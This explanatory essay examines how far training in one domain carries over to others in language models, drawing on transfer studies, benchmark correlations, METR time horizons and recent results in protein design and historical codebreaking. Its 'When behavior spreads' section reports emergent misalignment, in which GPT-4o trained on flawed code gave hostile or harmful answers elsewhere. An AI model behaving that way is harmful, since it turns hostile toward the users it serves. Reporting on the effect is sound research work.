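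Training in other domains readily raised scores in mathematics, code and science, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model was trained on those domains. Training in other domains also raised scores on easy mathematics tests much more than on the harder AIME. The copy trained on every domain did about as well in each one as the copy that specialized in it, so the domains did not noticeably interfere with one another.

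The gap is largest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full collection of 92,000 problems, including such puzzles, scored 39.4%. Three models that other groups had trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. Among 32-billion-parameter models, the broadly trained one scored 45.2% and the two others scored about 1%. The scoring gave partial credit, so scores this close to zero suggest that the other models often failed to produce a usable answer.

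Cheng and colleagues think that training in other domains improves models' performance in mathematics, code and science because the models saw so much of these subjects in pretraining. On this account, almost any reinforcement learning draws out skills the models already have, while logic puzzles require them to learn something new. Training would then transfer only to domains that the pretraining data covered well. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers inferred how common each domain was in the pretraining data rather than measuring it.

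*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, raised mathematics and code scores nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. The training probably made the model better at using algebra it already knew, since chat requests are unlikely to teach algebra. Gains in the other direction were weaker, and rewards based on checking a fixed answer improved answers to open-ended questions only to a limited extent.

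A gain can also come from a teacher model rather than from the training questions. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes a method in which a student model writes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model guides it. It reports that students who practised only on code or science questions generally improved at mathematics. The choice of teacher made more difference than the subject of the questions, so the students seem to have absorbed some of the teacher's mathematical ability while practising other subjects.

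The direction of transfer differs between studies. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in four domains and tested each in the other three. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the base model, measured by a guaranteed minimum accuracy rather than the score itself. Mathematics was the best domain to train on. Training on database queries gave its worst result on mathematics, although mathematics was among the easiest domains to improve in the six-domain study. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varies sharply with the training domain, and it proposes choosing what to train on next by estimating whether a step in one domain would help the others.

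Training on harder problems does not necessarily improve performance in other domains. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model mainly on difficult mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on AIME, up from 15.8% with the full range of difficulty. But its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy coding exercises, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%. A developer who wants the highest score on competition mathematics may therefore have to accept weaker performance on other tasks.

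### What imitation carries over

Training a model to imitate worked solutions can improve its performance in other domains when the solutions contain little except reasoning. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 symbolic problems with solutions written by larger models. The deduction problems required finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the induction problems required finding the next number in a sequence, and the abduction problems required working backward from a goal to the facts that would make it true. None required knowledge of the world. The tests were in ordinary language and included detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

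The largest gain on these realistic tests was 14.6 points, but this was the best of many combinations of student, teacher, training method and type of problem, and the typical result was more modest. Of 64 combinations, 50 improved on a test of choosing the likeliest explanation, 41 on a test of formal logic in everyday language, and only 18 on a test of explaining what a pronoun refers to. The training data were also closer to the tests than they look, since several tests are logic exercises with names and places added.

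Training on deduction transferred best, even to tasks that call for abduction. On the detective stories, the best Qwen model trained on deduction got 44.5% right, compared with 38.6% for the best one trained on abduction. Abduction had been the hardest for the models to learn. To improve performance on the detective stories, a developer would have done better to train on deduction, which the models learned most reliably, than on abduction, the obvious choice.

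Training a model on more worked solutions in one domain does not necessarily improve its performance in others. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained models on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in either mathematics or code. Models trained on one did poorly at the other, even after full pretraining. The researchers did not test a mixture of domains, which is what developers normally use.

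The same study shows how much a model can learn from practice in a single domain. A 14-billion-weight model that started with random weights and no pretraining solved 51% of a set of competitive programming problems after training on the worked solutions. A pretrained model of the same size solved 60% after the same training. The talkie repair experiment had no such comparison. In this study, practice accounts for most of the pretrained model's score, as the coverage view would predict, but competitive programming requires less knowledge of the world than most work does.

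### From one unfamiliar test to another

If training gave a model a general ability to handle new material, a model that did unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test should also do well on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pattern in seven models from two open families, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights. Each model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using at most 128 examples from one dataset. The researchers then tested it on seven other datasets, some written to expose models that rely on shortcuts.

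A simple correlation between two of these tests would be misleading, because a model that learns the task better will tend to improve on everything. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the effect of performance on the familiar test. They saved the model at many points during training and measured it on all the tests each time. Suppose that at one of these points it gets 80% on the familiar test. Judging by the whole run, a model at that level should get 60% on test A and 70% on test B. It actually gets 64% and 67%, so it is 4 points above expectation on A and 3 points below on B. Repeating the calculation at every point gives a list of differences for each test, and the partial correlation is

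*ρ* = correlation(actual A − expected A, actual B − expected B)

A positive value means the model tends to beat expectations on both tests at the same time, and a negative value means it tends to do better than expected on one when it does worse than expected on the other.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent correlation between tests. The same two tests could correlate strongly and positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. Final scores also varied widely. The largest OPT model they tested, with 30 billion weights, got 86.0% on one unfamiliar collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing would get 50%.

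All the tests used the same basic task, and some of the differences within a training run may be noise. But if success does not carry over reliably between two tests of sentence logic, a good result on a single unfamiliar test gives little reason to expect good results in a different subject. Claims about generalization should be based on several tests that are unfamiliar in different ways.

### Why scores on many tests rise together

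Comparisons between models seem to give the opposite result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of tests, and 0.68 even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

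Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, which raises the correlation without showing whether skills transfer between domains. Unlike Boglioni and colleagues, Epoch AI did not remove the effect of overall ability, because it wanted to measure that ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to account for models' test scores with as few factors as possible. The first factor is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, and the second captures the most of what remains. The first factor accounted for about half of the variation. It gave a positive weight to every test listed, from graduate-level science to fixing software, so a model that was good at one tended to be good at all of them. Many scores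 were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps using similar models, which may have strengthened the first factor.

The second factor was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at office tasks and using computers, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the factor is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

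The first factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, and improving it raises them all. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case. Companies' spending on training environments for particular industries also supports the contingent case, though there are reservations about that argument.

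A small example shows why the scores can't settle the matter. Suppose a new model scores 60% in coding, up from 40%, and 45% in reviewing contracts, up from 30%. The gain in contracts is

gain in contracts = *t* × gain in coding + *d*

where *t* is the rate of transfer and *d* is the effect of any training on contracts.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Coding only | Coding and contracts |
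| Gain in coding | 20 points | 20 points |
| Rate of transfer, *t* | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gain from contract data, *d* | 0 | 15 points |
| Gain in contracts | 0.75 × 20 + 0 = 15 points | 0 × 20 + 15 = 15 points |

An outsider sees the same scores, with both domains improving together, whether the gain comes from transfer or from contract data. A combination would also fit, such as a transfer rate of 0.25 plus 10 points from contract data.

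The laboratories could tell the cases apart by training another copy of each model without the contract data. Laboratory A's model would still score 45% on contracts, and laboratory B's would drop back to 30%. Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. If transfer is responsible, contract scores should rise when coding improves, even at companies with no interest in law. Scores should also rise in obscure subjects for which nobody sells training data. If separate training is responsible, scores should rise most on well-known tests and much less on private ones in a different format, as happened when Claude Opus 5 improved far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on the Witness puzzles. Epoch AI points out that choosing a suitably obscure subject is hard without knowing what the models trained on.

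### Task length across domains

Test scores in different domains have no common unit, so ten points in law may represent more or less improvement than ten points in coding. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses time instead. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its time horizon is one hour.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Leading models of the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and competition mathematics, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was roughly two years behind.

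These parallel trends don't show that progress in one domain caused progress in the other, because both laboratory A and laboratory B would produce them. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, but it is a separate system from the language models, so it provides little evidence about how far their gains spread.

The comparison is also rough. Many of the benchmarks had no timings from people, so METR had to estimate how long their tasks take. Benchmark tasks usually take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and they barely test the skills needed for management and nursing. In January, METR (2026) repeated that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Its main measurements cover mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*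 has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. A horizon of many hours in software therefore can't be used to predict the horizon in, say, accounting.

### Proteins and old ciphers

Models have recently succeeded at some tasks that look far from the domains they have practiced most. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialized biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to the news site UA.News. If each design independently had an 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.89²⁰).

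The model's training probably covered protein design. Biologists have published a vast amount about protein structure, along with sequences and software, and OpenAI has not said whether its graded tasks included biology. Specialized models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% does not measure the general model's skill alone. The result still suggests that a language model can apply reasoning and programming to a biological problem and direct other tools towards a solution. To measure transfer, OpenAI would have to compare the model with a version that had no extra training in biology, and with the specialized tools used alone.

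The historian Benjamin Breen describes a similar mixture of new subject matter and familiar skills. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) recounts how GPT-6 Astra broke a German army Enigma message from 10 July 1941 that had resisted decipherment. Breen thinks the key step was noticing all the information that was available. In July 2026, Frode Weierud, a researcher of historical ciphers, had posted a note about newly found collections of related messages in the German federal archive, some of them in plain text. Astra appears to have found the note, but Weierud could not tell how the model had obtained some of the files it cited.

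Breen also used Astra to identify the French alchemical text behind a Latin passage by Isaac Newton, apparently for the first time. He writes that such results were out of reach a year earlier. But he expects models to help with only a fairly narrow set of historical problems. These are problems where experts have already defined the question, the sources are digitized, a solution can be proved right or wrong, and programming and a knowledge of several languages are useful. He thinks the lack of clear proof largely explains why models have achieved so much less in the humanities than in mathematics.

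Codebreaking is close to mathematics and programming, and tracing a text across languages is close to what pretraining trains a model to do. Both are transfer in the sense that the model solved problems it could not have practised, much as it did with open conjectures. They do not show that the same skills would help it explain why a revolution happened, where the evidence is incomplete and historians disagree about what counts as an answer.

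### When behavior spreads

Changes in behavior can spread much further than changes in ability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It had not learned new abilities outside code. A pretrained model can already produce both helpful and malicious text, and a little training can change which kind it tends to write.

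Harmless habits can spread in the same way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. Training on examples alone hardly affected its answers to other questions. When the training text also gave the reason for the box, the model boxed almost all its other answers. Even an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was part of a larger set led it to box 62.5% of them, which the researchers could not explain.

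Habits of this kind can look like ability. If mathematics training teaches a model to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer, its scores will rise on any test that requires one, even if it knows no more about the subject. This may be what happened on the planning test in Huan's experiment. The improvement is still useful to someone who needs a clear answer, but a few examples in the prompt might have produced it too. A fair test of transfer would therefore give the original model such examples before comparing it with the trained model.

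### Forecasts about AI research

Many forecasts of rapid progress assume that AI will first become very good at AI research and that other fields will then benefit. This could happen through direct transfer, if practice at designing AI experiments and writing code also makes a model better at chemistry or law. The training experiments support limited transfer, since practice in mathematics brought models modest gains in science and programming but left their scores on zebra puzzles close to zero. AI research consists largely of software and mathematics, so direct gains are most likely in fields that also rely on code, statistics and work that can be checked quickly.

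The other route, which doesn't need transfer, is for automated researchers to find more efficient training methods and build practice tasks for one field after another. Epoch AI writes that, in the contingent case, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for". With automated research, each improvement would require fewer resources. Progress could then be broad and fast even if almost nothing learned in one field helped in the next, provided developers kept choosing new fields to work on.

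The two routes lead to different forecasts for fields that are hard to practise. Strong direct transfer would improve a model's work in nursing or management without anyone building a training task for either field. If developers have to train models for each field separately, progress depends on how quickly they can collect examples and judge the results. A computer can check a program in seconds, but a protein has to be tested in a laboratory, and it may take a year to learn whether a manager's decision was right, a wait that faster AI research does little to shorten. A forecaster who expects every field to follow AI research by a fixed interval therefore assumes either strong transfer, which the experiments have not found, or a quick way to measure success in every field.
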